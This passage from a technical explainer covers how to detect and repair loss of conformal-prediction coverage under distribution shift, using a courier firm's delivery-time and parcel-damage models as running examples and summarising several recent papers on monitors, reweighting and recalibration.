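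Comparing the live miss rate with the validation rate takes many outcomes when the loss is small. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 held-out cases gave an upper bound about 2.5 points above the observed error rate. If the courier firm's upper bound is 12.5% and it tolerates two more points, the lower bound on the live miss rate must exceed 14.5% to signal a loss. At 85% coverage the true miss rate is 15%, and even a bound designed to be checked only once would need about 20,000 outcomes, more than a year of deliveries, to come within half a point of it. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that a fixed limit can replace the comparison. If the firm decides that a miss rate above 12% is unacceptable whatever the rate was at validation, bets against 12% detect 85% coverage after about 750 outcomes on average.

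### Separating covariate shift from concept shift

An alarm is more useful if it also indicates what kind of change has happened. WATCH, a method from Prinster and colleagues, runs two martingales side by side. One uses only the features, so it can detect only a change in P(X). The other uses the model's scores and weights earlier cases unequally when it calculates each p-value.

The weights account for a change in the mix of cases. The furniture contract tripled the share of long trips and halved the share of short ones, so each earlier long trip gets a weight of 3 and each earlier short trip a weight of 0.5. Large errors are now more common among both the live scores and the reweighted earlier scores, so the p-values remain uniform. The first martingale detects the change in features and starts this reweighting, and the two martingales together suggest a diagnosis.

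| Features-only martingale | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Grows | Stays low | Mild covariate shift |
| Grows | Grows | Covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
| Stays low | Grows | Concept shift |

The parking rule would give the third pattern. If the contract and the parking rule took effect together, however, both martingales would grow, and the result would look like an extreme covariate shift. WATCH also assumes that the prediction sets use the same weights as the monitor. If the firm keeps its old threshold after the furniture contract, coverage is 80%, but the weighted martingale stays low. (Prinster and colleagues have since corrected their theory, which had left out a key assumption, and report that this does not affect their experiments.)

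*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates two kinds of change in a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance, and early repayments rise everywhere. The model's probabilities are then too low, but it may still correctly rank borrowers by how likely they are to repay early.

Xu assumes that the log-odds of repayment are α + βθ, where θ is the log-odds that the model predicts. A refinancing wave changes the level, α, while the slope, β, measures how strongly the model's scores are related to repayment. To test the slope alone, Xu takes the number of repayments each month as given and considers only which loans they were. Suppose one of two loans was repaid, and the model's log-odds were one unit higher for the first. The probability that it was the first is

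e^β / (e^β + 1),

which is 73% if β is 1 and 50% if β is 0. The level has cancelled out, so a refinancing wave cannot set off this test by itself.

Xu applied the method to mortgages from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage finance company, using two versions of the model, one retrained every January and one frozen in 2015. On held-out data from January 2016 to August 2025, the monitor of the level first raised an alarm in January 2018 for both versions. The test for a slope below its tolerated minimum never raised one for either. A more sensitive rule, which looks for any change in the slope, detected a fall for the frozen model in April 2018 and, in a supplementary run, a rise for the retrained one in August 2019. Ordinary dashboards would have been hard to interpret over the same period, because a simulation with a constant slope reproduced 70% of the month-to-month variance in the retrained model's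 AUC. Most of those movements therefore need not have meant that the model's scores had become less informative. The method monitors probabilities rather than prediction sets, and it depends on the logistic formula and on loans being independent within each month.

### Using the full forecast, or fewer outcomes

For models that predict a whole probability distribution, Farran's PITMonitor finds where each outcome falls in that distribution. If the model predicts a normal distribution with a mean of 40 minutes and a standard deviation of 10, a parcel that takes 50 minutes falls at the 84th percentile. If the model is well calibrated, these percentiles are uniformly distributed. PITMonitor ranks each new percentile among the earlier ones and bets on the ranks, using a histogram of where earlier ranks fell. Because the date of change is unknown, it spreads its initial wealth over all possible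 starting times.

Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with a change after 2,500 cases. It raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of them and detected the change in the other 96.2%. The average delay was 77 cases for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for a change that began in a small region of the features and spread in stages. ADWIN, an older method with an adjustable window, detected the same three changes after 27, 27 and 115 cases, with false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. But ADWIN has no guarantee on false alarms over an unlimited stream, so its rate may be higher on longer streams. Several other detectors, run with their default settings, raised false alarms in more than 90% of the streams.

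PITMonitor also estimates when the change happened, with an average error of 1.2 cases for the abrupt change. Because it tests for any change in calibration, it can raise an alarm when a model improves. It does not detect errors that have been constant since monitoring began. If a firm promotes the best of 20 models and that model's coverage is 84% from the first day, PITMonitor has no change to detect, but a count of misses would reveal the problem within about a week.

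When checking every outcome is too expensive, a second model can estimate the unchecked ones. Suppose the courier firm opens 100 parcels and finds that its prediction sets missed the true condition of 14% of them. The second model's labels give a miss rate of 11% for the same parcels and 12% for 1,500 unopened ones. The second model's rate was three points too low for the opened parcels, so the firm adds three points to the 12% and estimates a miss rate of 15%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the second model is, because the checked cases correct its average error.

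The gain in the experiments was modest. Each step had one true outcome and 15 estimated ones. On images with increasing noise, the true risk passed its limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for true outcomes alone. On questions for a language model, the risk passed its limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the new method and 530 with true outcomes alone. Both experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would have delayed all the alarms. More accurate second models gave earlier alarms. The method needs some true outcomes from every period, so it helps when outcomes are costly to check but does not shorten the year a lender must wait for them.

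### When the monitor's own premises fail

Like the certificate, all these guarantees depend on assumptions about the stream of outcomes. Podkopaev and Ramdas let the distribution drift but still assume that cases are independent. The bets on misses require every delivery to have at most a 10% chance of a miss, given everything that happened before it.

Deliveries made on the same day can violate this premise. In the earlier example, one day in five is bad, with a miss rate of 30% instead of the usual 5%. A typical bad day has 15 misses in 50 deliveries, which multiplies the firm's wealth by 1.5¹⁵ × 0.944³⁵, or about 59. If the first day after promotion is bad, the monitor will probably raise an alarm that day, even though long-run coverage is exactly on target.

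One remedy is to bet once a day. Suppose, for simplicity, that the firm can identify a bad day by its miss rate. Its wealth doubles after a bad day and falls by a quarter after a good one. With one bad day in five, wealth is multiplied on average by 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the bet is fair. If two days in five become bad, coverage falls to 85%, and wealth takes about a month on average to reach 20. If deliveries were independent, the alarm would have come in about five days.

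*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a further source of dependence, overlapping outcomes. Its models forecast the next 96 steps of a time series and make a new forecast at every step, so the outcomes of consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values. A large surprise therefore affects 96 scores in a row. Outcomes would overlap in the same way if a lender predicted each month how many payments a borrower would miss over the next twelve months.

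A conformal test martingale with an alarm level of 20 was run 60 times on simulated data in which nothing changed. Ville's inequality would allow about 3 false alarms. The test raised 2 or 3, depending on how ties were broken, when each forecast had a separate outcome, but 58 or 59 when the outcomes overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast removes the overlap and restores the guarantee if the scoring rule is fixed and correct, but discards about 99% of the scores. On real data, Han and colleagues found alarms even when no model was adapting, because real forecast errors also depend on each other for other reasons.

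Han and colleagues also found that when a model keeps learning after deployment, a monitor that watches its errors may never react to a lasting change, because the model adapts and its errors soon return to normal. They added a lasting change to 45 runs and looked for an alarm within the next 960 steps. A monitor on the errors of the original, frozen model raised an alarm in 28 runs, while a monitor on the adapting model's errors raised none. A firm that updates its model continuously can therefore learn more by also running the original version in the background and recording its errors. Neither monitor had a valid false-alarm guarantee on these data, although the frozen model's monitor raised no alarms in the 45 matching runs without the change.

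### False alarms, delay and slow declines

Lowering the false-alarm rate always delays detection, but with a well-chosen bet the added delay is small because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the alarm level. The table gives approximate delays for CUSUM applied to the courier firm's bets on misses when coverage suddenly falls to 85%, ignoring chance fluctuations.

| Average time between false alarms, at least | Alarm level | Delay | Extra misses before the alarm |
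|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,500 | 12 days | 30 |
| 1 year | 18,250 | 16 days | 40 |
| 10 years | 182,500 | 20 days | 50 |

Going from one false alarm a year to one in ten years delays detection by about four days and ten misses. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the firm does after an alarm. If it only checks a sample of deliveries, a yearly false alarm does little harm. An automatic response can do much more. Across 450 of Han and colleagues' runs, most of them with deliberately corrupted data, the system's response to alarms made the forecasts diverge in 60 runs. Removing one part of that response, a reset of the adapting model's uncertainty estimates, reduced the number to 1.

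Detection takes longer when a monitor has to ignore one kind of change while looking for another. In simulations of a large fall in the slope, Xu's monitor took a median of 45 months to raise an alarm, while a simpler CUSUM took 16. But the CUSUM also raised an alarm in 81% of simulations in which only the level had shifted, while Xu's monitor raised none.

Slow declines are the hardest to detect. Suppose the courier firm uses the alarm level for one false alarm a year, and coverage falls by one point a month instead of dropping to 85% at once. The bets start to make money only when the miss rate passes about 12.4%, which takes about 70 days. By then there have been about 42 extra misses, slightly more than the sudden drop causes before its alarm. The alarm for the slow decline comes after about four months, when coverage is 86% and there have been about 120 extra misses, three times as many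 as with the sudden drop. The slow decline causes fewer extra misses per day, but it continues for much longer before the evidence is strong enough to trigger the alarm.

A smaller stake, chosen for 88% coverage, would reduce the number of extra misses during the slow decline from about 120 to 92, but raise the number after the sudden drop from 40 to about 60. The best stake therefore depends on which kind of loss the firm considers more likely.

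## What can restore coverage, and on what premises

To restore coverage after an alarm shows that it has fallen, the courier firm has to change the threshold, the model, or the set of orders for which it uses the model. Each repair replaces the original certificate's premise, exchangeability, with another premise that can also fail.

### Reweighting for covariate shift

If only the mix of cases has changed, the old scores are still useful, but they appear in the wrong proportions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects the proportions with weights. The weight w(x) is the density of the features x among live cases divided by their density among calibration cases. For the furniture contract, the weights are 3 for a long trip and 0.5 for a short one, as in the previous section.

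For a new order with features x, the threshold is the 90% quantile of a distribution that gives the i-th calibration score the probability

w(Xᵢ) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)]

and gives the rest, w(x) divided by the same sum, to an infinite score. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule from the first section.

The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose we see all n + 1 cases but not which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the density of any ordering is the product of the old densities times the weight of the case in last place. Case i is therefore the new one with probability proportional to w(Xᵢ), which makes the new score a draw from the weighted distribution. It lies at or below the 90% quantile of that distribution with probability at least 90%. As before, an infinite score replaces the new case's unknown score.

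In the courier example, the threshold rises from 16.4 to about 22.3 minutes, assuming normally distributed errors within each kind of trip. The repair restores total coverage to 90%, but coverage is 99% on short trips and only 84% on long ones.

It also makes the threshold less certain, because a few heavily weighted cases now largely determine it. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

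(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With 999 calibration deliveries, of which 200 are long, deployed coverage varies roughly as much as it would with about 500 ordinary cases.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with 5,000 random splits and an artificial covariate shift. At a 90% target, average coverage was 90.2% without the shift, 82.2% with it, and 90.8% after reweighting with the true weights. Coverage also varied more between splits after reweighting.

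The guarantee holds only if the distribution of Y given X has not changed, the weights are right, and every kind of live case was possible in the calibration data. The parking rule violates the first condition. It changes no features, so every weight is 1, the threshold stays at 16.4 minutes and coverage stays at 74%. The island deliveries by ferry violate the third condition, since no calibration delivery resembles them. If a kind of order is only very rare in the calibration data, the problem is at least visible in the interval. With 999 calibration deliveries, an order with a weight above about 111 gives the infinite score more than 10% of the total weight, so its interval is the whole number line.

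### Reweighting for label shift

Angelopoulos and colleagues handle label shift the same way, but with the ratio of outcome frequencies instead of feature frequencies. Podkopaev and Ramdas worked out this version for classifiers in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021). At the depot with the faulty sorting machine, damaged parcels rise from one in 16 to one in two, so each damaged calibration parcel gets a weight of 8 and each intact one about 0.53. The new parcel's class is unknown, so the software tries each class in turn and gives the infinite score that class's weight.

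The firm doesn't know the new share of damaged parcels either, but it can estimate that share without live outcomes. In the earlier example, dents appeared in 30% of the photographs, which implied, under label shift, that half the parcels were damaged. Black Box Shift Estimation, one of the methods that Podkopaev and Ramdas list, does the same calculation with the classifier's predictions instead of dents, and it works for any number of classes.

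If the change was really a covariate shift, only 10% of those parcels were damaged. The right weight for a damaged parcel would then be about 1.6, but the firm would be using 8.

### When the estimated weights collapse

With two kinds of trip, the firm can find the weights by counting. With many features, it can train a second classifier to tell live cases from calibration cases and use the classifier's odds as weights. Given equal numbers of old and new orders, a long trip is three times as likely to be a new order as an old one, so a good classifier gives it a 75% chance of being new, or odds of 3 to 1, which is the correct weight.

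*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied this reweighting to four models that flag harmful prompts. Each model represents a prompt as an embedding of 768 to 4,096 numbers. Leong used 300 calibration prompts and 200 prompts from after the shift, and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four models, the second classifier separated old from new prompts perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt a near-zero probability of being new, so every weight was set to the minimum of 0.1. Equal weights leave the old proportions unchanged, so the reweighting had no effect, and the software reported no error.

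A classifier can achieve such a separation even when there is nothing to learn. A flat boundary can separate 500 points in 768 dimensions no matter how they are labelled, unless the points line up in some special way. Leong checked this by splitting unshifted prompts into two random groups. For one model, the classifier reached 94% accuracy on its training data, but its AUC on held-out data was 0.53, close to chance.

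The effective sample size was also misleading. It was 300, the maximum, for the three collapsed models, and a value that high would normally be a good sign. The table shows results for one kind of shift, in which jailbreak prompts from public collections replaced harmless prompts. The target coverage was 90%.

| Safety classifier | Coverage without weights | Coverage with weights | Effective sample size | Coverage after reduction to 32 dimensions |
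|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83% | 99% | 88 | – |
| Text-Moderation | 79% | 81% | 300 | – |
| Llama Guard | 54% | 56% | 300 | 88.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 69% | 77% | 300 | 89.5% |

The small gains for the collapsed models come at least partly from the formula. Leong gave the new case a fixed weight of 1, while the 300 calibration weights added up to only 30. This raised the quantile level from 90.3% to 93% and made the sets slightly larger for a reason unrelated to the shift.

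For the last column, Leong compressed each embedding to 32 dimensions by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Leong reports coverage gains of 33 points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. The ShieldGemma figure appears to be measured from coverage without weights. The collapsed weights had already added 7.5 points, so compression may account for only about 13. At 64 dimensions ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and at 128 both models' weights did.

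Leong's result is weak evidence that reweighting works, even after compression. Leong measured the recovery on only one type of shift and did not measure how large the prediction sets became. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the later ones carried the label "harmful", so the class mix changed along with the features. Scores from harmless prompts cannot show how a model scores harmful ones, and coverage may have risen only because a higher threshold puts both labels in more sets. Leong describes the procedure as a heuristic without a coverage guarantee. The collapse is better established, and a team can check for it by plotting the weights before using them.

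### Giving recent cases more weight

If the firm does not know what changed, it can still assume that recent deliveries resemble the next one more than old deliveries do. Barber and colleagues suggest a weight of ρ for the latest calibration delivery, ρ² for the one before, and so on, where ρ is slightly below 1. The infinite score gets a weight of 1. The firm must fix the weights before seeing the scores.

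A smaller ρ limits the effect of drift but uses fewer cases. With a long log, the effective sample size is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The table uses the gradual drift from the earlier section, in which the distance between two deliveries' distributions grows by at most 1/10,000 for each delivery between them. The last column gives the limit from the coverage-gap theorem.

| ρ | Deliveries until the weight halves | Effective sample size | Standard deviation of coverage | Largest possible gap from drift |
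|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 | 39 | 4.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.99 | 69 | 199 | 2.1 points | 2 points |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,999 | 0.7 points | 18 points |

With 999 equally weighted deliveries, the same drift allowed a gap of about ten points. Setting ρ to 0.99 reduces the gap to two points, but deployed coverage then varies as much as it would with about 200 calibration cases. If ρ is below 0.9, the infinite score has more than 10% of the total weight and no finite interval is possible.

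Barber and colleagues prove that, with their decaying weights, coverage is still at least 90% on average when the cases are exchangeable. The weights of Tibshirani and colleagues lose this guarantee if the density ratios are wrongly estimated, even when there was no shift to correct. On the Australian electricity records, the decaying weights kept coverage near the target through the long stretch in which ordinary conformal prediction lost it.

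The premise that the most recent deliveries are the most like the next one fails after a sudden change. With ρ at 0.99, it takes 69 deliveries after a bridge closure for the new route to carry half the total weight, so the threshold mostly reflects the old route for more than a day. The premise also fails when earlier conditions recur, since the deliveries most like this December's may be last December's. Label delay is a greater problem for a lender, because the latest outcomes it knows are for loans made a year ago.

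### Adjusting the threshold after every outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. It raises the threshold after a miss and lowers it slightly after a hit. In the form given by Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, the rule is

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η (missₜ − α),

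where missₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, α is the tolerated miss rate, and η is the step size. If α is 0.10 and η is 2 minutes, a miss adds 1.8 minutes to the threshold and a hit subtracts 0.2.

Suppose the standard deviation of the delivery errors has just doubled to 20 minutes. Ten deliveries might then go as follows.

| Delivery | Threshold (min) | Absolute error (min) | Result | Next threshold (min) |
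|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 | 9 | Hit | 16.2 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 21 | Miss | 18.0 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 5 | Hit | 17.8 |
| 4 | 17.8 | 30 | Miss | 19.6 |
| 5 | 19.6 | 14 | Hit | 19.4 |
| 6 | 19.4 | 2 | Hit | 19.2 |
| 7 | 19.2 | 25 | Miss | 21.0 |
| 8 | 21.0 | 17 | Hit | 20.8 |
| 9 | 20.8 | 11 | Hit | 20.6 |
| 10 | 20.6 | 33 | Miss | 22.4 |

The eighth delivery would have been a miss under the old threshold. Four misses in ten are still far too many, but the threshold has already risen by six minutes. Ignoring chance fluctuations, it would reach about 28 minutes after about 40 deliveries, and coverage at that threshold is 84%.

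The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After T deliveries with M misses in total, the threshold has moved by

q_T₊₁ − q₁ = η (M − αT), so M/T = α + (q_T₊₁ − q₁)/(ηT).

In the table, this is 0.10 + 6/20 = 0.40, the observed miss rate. If the threshold stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the miss rate approaches α.

Suppose no error exceeds some limit B. When the threshold is above B, a miss is impossible, so the threshold can only fall. When it is below zero, the prediction set is empty and every delivery is a miss, so the threshold can only rise. The threshold therefore stays between −ηα and B + η(1 − α), and after T deliveries the miss rate differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT). If errors never exceed two hours, the difference is at most 6.1 percentage points after 1,000 deliveries and 0.6 after 10,000. The argument doesn't use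 probability, so it holds for any sequence of deliveries, even one that an opponent chose to defeat the rule.

### The objection to a long-run average

Liang and colleagues repeat an objection from earlier work that prediction sets can reach the target average coverage while ignoring the data. For instance, the firm could quote an interval of several days for nine of every ten deliveries and an empty interval for the tenth. Its coverage would be exactly 90%, but customers would learn nothing about when their deliveries would arrive.

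Adaptive conformal inference can produce this pattern by itself if the step size is badly chosen. Suppose η is 1,000 minutes, the threshold starts at −1, and no error ever reaches 99 minutes. The first prediction set is empty, so the delivery is a miss and the threshold jumps to 899 minutes. The next nine deliveries are all hits, each lowering the threshold by 100, so it is back at −1 for the eleventh. A reasonable step size reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. At η = 2, even if the error distribution does not change, the threshold varies around 16.4 minutes with a standard deviation of about two minutes, and coverage at any moment varies by about four percentage points.

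Liang and colleagues therefore measure the coverage error at each delivery instead of the average. They define regret as the expected absolute difference between 90% and the chance of a hit given everything that has happened so far, summed over all deliveries. Coverage that is too high on one delivery therefore cannot offset coverage that is too low on another. In the pattern above, nine deliveries contribute 0.1 each and the empty set contributes 0.9, so regret grows by 1.8 every ten deliveries even though average coverage is exactly 90%.

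Regret cannot be zero even without drift, because the firm has to estimate the threshold. With ordinary calibration on all past outcomes, regret would grow to about 48 over 10,000 stable deliveries, an average of about half a percentage point per delivery. Liang and colleagues propose DriftOCP, which tests for drift and changes its calibration data accordingly. They prove that, if the model and score were trained on separate data, its regret is within a logarithmic factor of the best any method could guarantee, for both sudden changes and smooth drift.

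This stronger result rests on the assumption that the cases are independent, which adaptive conformal inference does not need. Days with heavy rain violate that assumption because misses cluster on those days. A drift test could then flag a single rainy day as a lasting change and discard useful calibration data.

### When outcomes are missing

An online rule can't update its threshold until outcomes arrive. If a lender's outcomes take a year, its threshold stays the same for that year. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that can handle outcomes that arrive only at random times, or only when the prediction set contains them. It also presents a method for a harder setting, in which the system never learns the outcome of any case for which it gave a prediction set.

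For each case, the system either gives a prediction set or asks for the true label. One application is a low-compute monitor that screens a language model's inputs and passes some to a human reviewer, whose labels are the only outcomes anyone sees.

The system picks cases for review at random. Each label shows which of, say, 20 candidate thresholds would have covered that case, including those the system did not use. If the system sends one case in ten for review, each label counts as ten cases. For later cases, the system is more likely to choose thresholds that did well on the labelled ones.

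Skalse and colleagues derive the coverage guarantee from a reward. The reward is 0 for a miss and at most 1 for a hit, and smaller thresholds get larger rewards for a hit. The loosest threshold, which includes every possible label, always gets a reward of β, which the user chooses. The method's total reward is close to that of the best fixed threshold, so its average reward is not much below β. Coverage is at least as high as the average reward, because only hits are rewarded and each gets at most 1.

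Over T cases, the method sends a fraction T^(−1/3) for review on average, and expected coverage is at least β minus a term that shrinks at the same slow rate. With 20 candidate thresholds, the bound allows expected coverage to fall short of β by about 21 percentage points after 10,000 cases and 4.5 points after a million. The calculation counts each case sent for review as a miss, so coverage among the actual predictions can be higher.

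The guarantee assumes that the system's choices don't affect the stream of cases. This assumption fails in a hospital where staff treat the patients the system flags. For a lender, asking for true outcomes would also be expensive, since the only way to learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid is to lend the money. If nobody ever asks for outcomes, the impossibility argument applies again.

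### Calibrating on fresh cases

The most direct repair is to collect new outcomes and repeat the calibration. At 50 deliveries a day, the firm has 999 new cases in 20 days. The original proof then applies again, provided the next deliveries are exchangeable with the new cases.

Fresh calibration restores coverage but leaves the intervals wider than before. After the parking rule, the new threshold would be about 22 minutes, because the model still predicts the old times for short trips. Adding 10.7 minutes to those predictions would bring the threshold back to 16.4 minutes, but the firm should calibrate the corrected model on cases it did not use to find the correction.

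Repeated calibration also raises the chance that at least one certificate is wrong. If each certificate independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, that chance reaches 99.4% after 100 certificates. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) proposes a protocol that controls this cumulative risk, designed for a question-answering service in which a language model scores a fixed list of answers and returns a set of them. The protocol has three rules.

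1. Choose the new model or settings first, and only then draw the calibration cases.
2. Charge every calibration attempt, including abandoned ones, to a single error budget for the whole life of the service.
3. Fix the threshold and the monitor's next bet before each question arrives.

Each certificate states an allowance, an upper confidence bound on the miss rate of the threshold in use. The firm then bets on misses, as in the previous section, to test whether the miss rate exceeds the allowance, and it keeps its accumulated betting wealth when it changes the model. If the error budgets for betting and calibration are 2.5% each, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however many times the model changes.

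The allowance can be much looser than the target. With a 10% target and a 1.25% chance of error, it is 17.5% for 100 calibration questions and would be about 12.2% for 999.

The certificate also depends on the scores in each period between two changes having the same distribution as that period's calibration data. The distribution may differ freely from one period to the next. If it drifts within a period, the certificate no longer describes the live miss rate, and the monitor raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that misses exceed the allowance.

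Dubey and Huo tested what happens when a service replaces its model with a smaller one. They calibrated each model on 100 questions and simulated 200 streams. With fresh scores from the new model, the miss rate was 8.9% before and after the swap, against a target of 10%. When they calibrated the new model with the old model's scores instead, the miss rate after the swap rose to 15.4%. The smaller model gives correct answers worse scores, so it needs a looser threshold, averaging 5.58 instead of 4.92.

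The monitor raised no alarm in any of the 200 streams with the wrong threshold, because 15.4% is below the allowance of 17.5%. A service with so few calibration cases can therefore miss its target by half without violating its certificate.

The size of the effect depends on how differently the two models score their answers. For a second pair of models with more similar scores, the miss rate was 13.1% with fresh scores and 13.7% with old ones. Dubey and Huo give no uncertainty for these averages, and they drew the questions repeatedly from small fixed pools.

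Another part of the test shows that new cases must also come from the current distribution. When questions on an unfamiliar subject gradually took over the stream, the protocol replaced the model and calibrated the replacement on unused questions from the old subjects. The replacement's miss rate was still 21% to 22% and exceeded the allowance in every stream. Adjusting the threshold online would have avoided most of those misses but could have hidden the change from anyone who watched only the miss rate.

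### Learning where the old model fails

New labelled cases can also show which predictions to distrust. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) keep the old model and divide the new cases into two parts. They use one part to train an audit model that predicts whether the old model's answer is right, and the other for calibration.

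Suppose the courier firm starts using glossy packaging, and reflections in the photographs make the parcel classifier unreliable. The classifier labels a glossy parcel as damaged with 95% confidence, but the audit model estimates only a 60% chance that this label is right. The combined prediction becomes 60% damaged and 40% intact, so the prediction set is more likely to contain both labels. The prediction sets for plain cardboard parcels stay small.

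Ordinary split conformal prediction then sets the threshold for the combined predictions. As long as future parcels are exchangeable with the second part of the new cases, total coverage is at least 90% even if the audit model is useless. A useless audit model only gives large sets to the wrong parcels. Zhou and colleagues report that the method substantially raised coverage for the harder cases in their experiments. However, it leaves fewer cases for calibration.

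A second version aims for 90% coverage in each of two groups, the parcels on which the old model is reliable and those on which it isn't. This guarantee does depend on the audit model. If the unreliable group contains 20% of parcels and the audit model puts 2% of all parcels in the wrong group, coverage in the unreliable group could be up to 11 points below the target.

### The repairs compared

| Repair | Premise | Outcomes needed | Guarantee | What happens when the premise fails |
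|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by features | Only P(X) changed; weights are correct | No new ones | 90% on average | No correction under the parking rule; estimated weights can collapse |
| Reweighting by class | Only P(Y) changed; weights are correct | No new ones | 90% on average | Weights can be several times too large |
| Time-decayed weights | Recent cases resemble the next one | Recent ones | 90% minus a bounded gap | Slow response to a sudden change |
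| Adaptive conformal inference | Errors have an upper limit | After every case | 90% in the long run | Long delays leave the threshold out of date |
| DriftOCP | Cases are independent | After every case | Small error at each time, added up | Bad days can look like drift |
| Random questions | Cases do not react to the system | A small random share | Near β on average over many cases | The labels no longer represent the other cases |
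| Certified refresh | Scores are stable within each period | A new block for every change | Miss rate within the allowance, with high confidence | Misses can rise until the monitor reacts |
| Audit model | New labelled cases resemble future ones | One new block in two parts | 90% on average | Coverage falls as it did for the old model |
| Withdrawal | The fallback is acceptable | A random sample, to justify a return | None for the fallback | The fallback may be worse than the model |

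If the firm promoted the best of 20 models and that model's coverage was 84% from the start, reweighting would do nothing, because no distribution has changed. Recalibrating on new cases would work, because those cases weren't used to choose the model.

### Withdrawing the model

If the firm cannot defend any of these premises, or needs more outcomes before it can apply a repair, it can stop using the model. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to do so. Its system requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper confidence bound on the current error rate. While the bound is within the tolerance, the model keeps running, with simple corrections such as recalibration where needed. When the bound exceeds the tolerance, the system stops predicting or hands cases to a person, then returns to an earlier version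 of the model or retrains it.

Under this rule, a firm may have to stop using a sound model simply because its miss rate is uncertain. Suppose the courier firm tolerates a miss rate of 12% and the true rate is 10%. It needs about 600 sampled outcomes before a 95% confidence bound typically falls below 12%, even if it checks only once. A bound that stays valid under repeated checks needs more outcomes. At 50 deliveries a day, the firm would have to wait at least 12 days before it could use a working model.

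The guarantee holds only if the firm samples at random from the recent cases. If it looks only at deliveries that customers complained about, it will overestimate the miss rate. Random sampling also does not solve label delay, since a lender cannot calculate a bound for this month's loans from any sample it can label today.

Returning to an earlier version helps if the new version caused the loss, as in a badly calibrated model swap. It doesn't help with the parking rule, because every earlier version also predicts the old delivery times. A retrained model needs its own calibration and test before promotion, so Lamaakal and colleagues also set a minimum time between retrainings.

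While the model is withdrawn, the courier firm can quote customers a wide delivery window that a dispatcher considers safe and keep calculating the model's intervals in the background. Each delivery adds a calibration case from current conditions, and customers never see an interval the firm cannot support.
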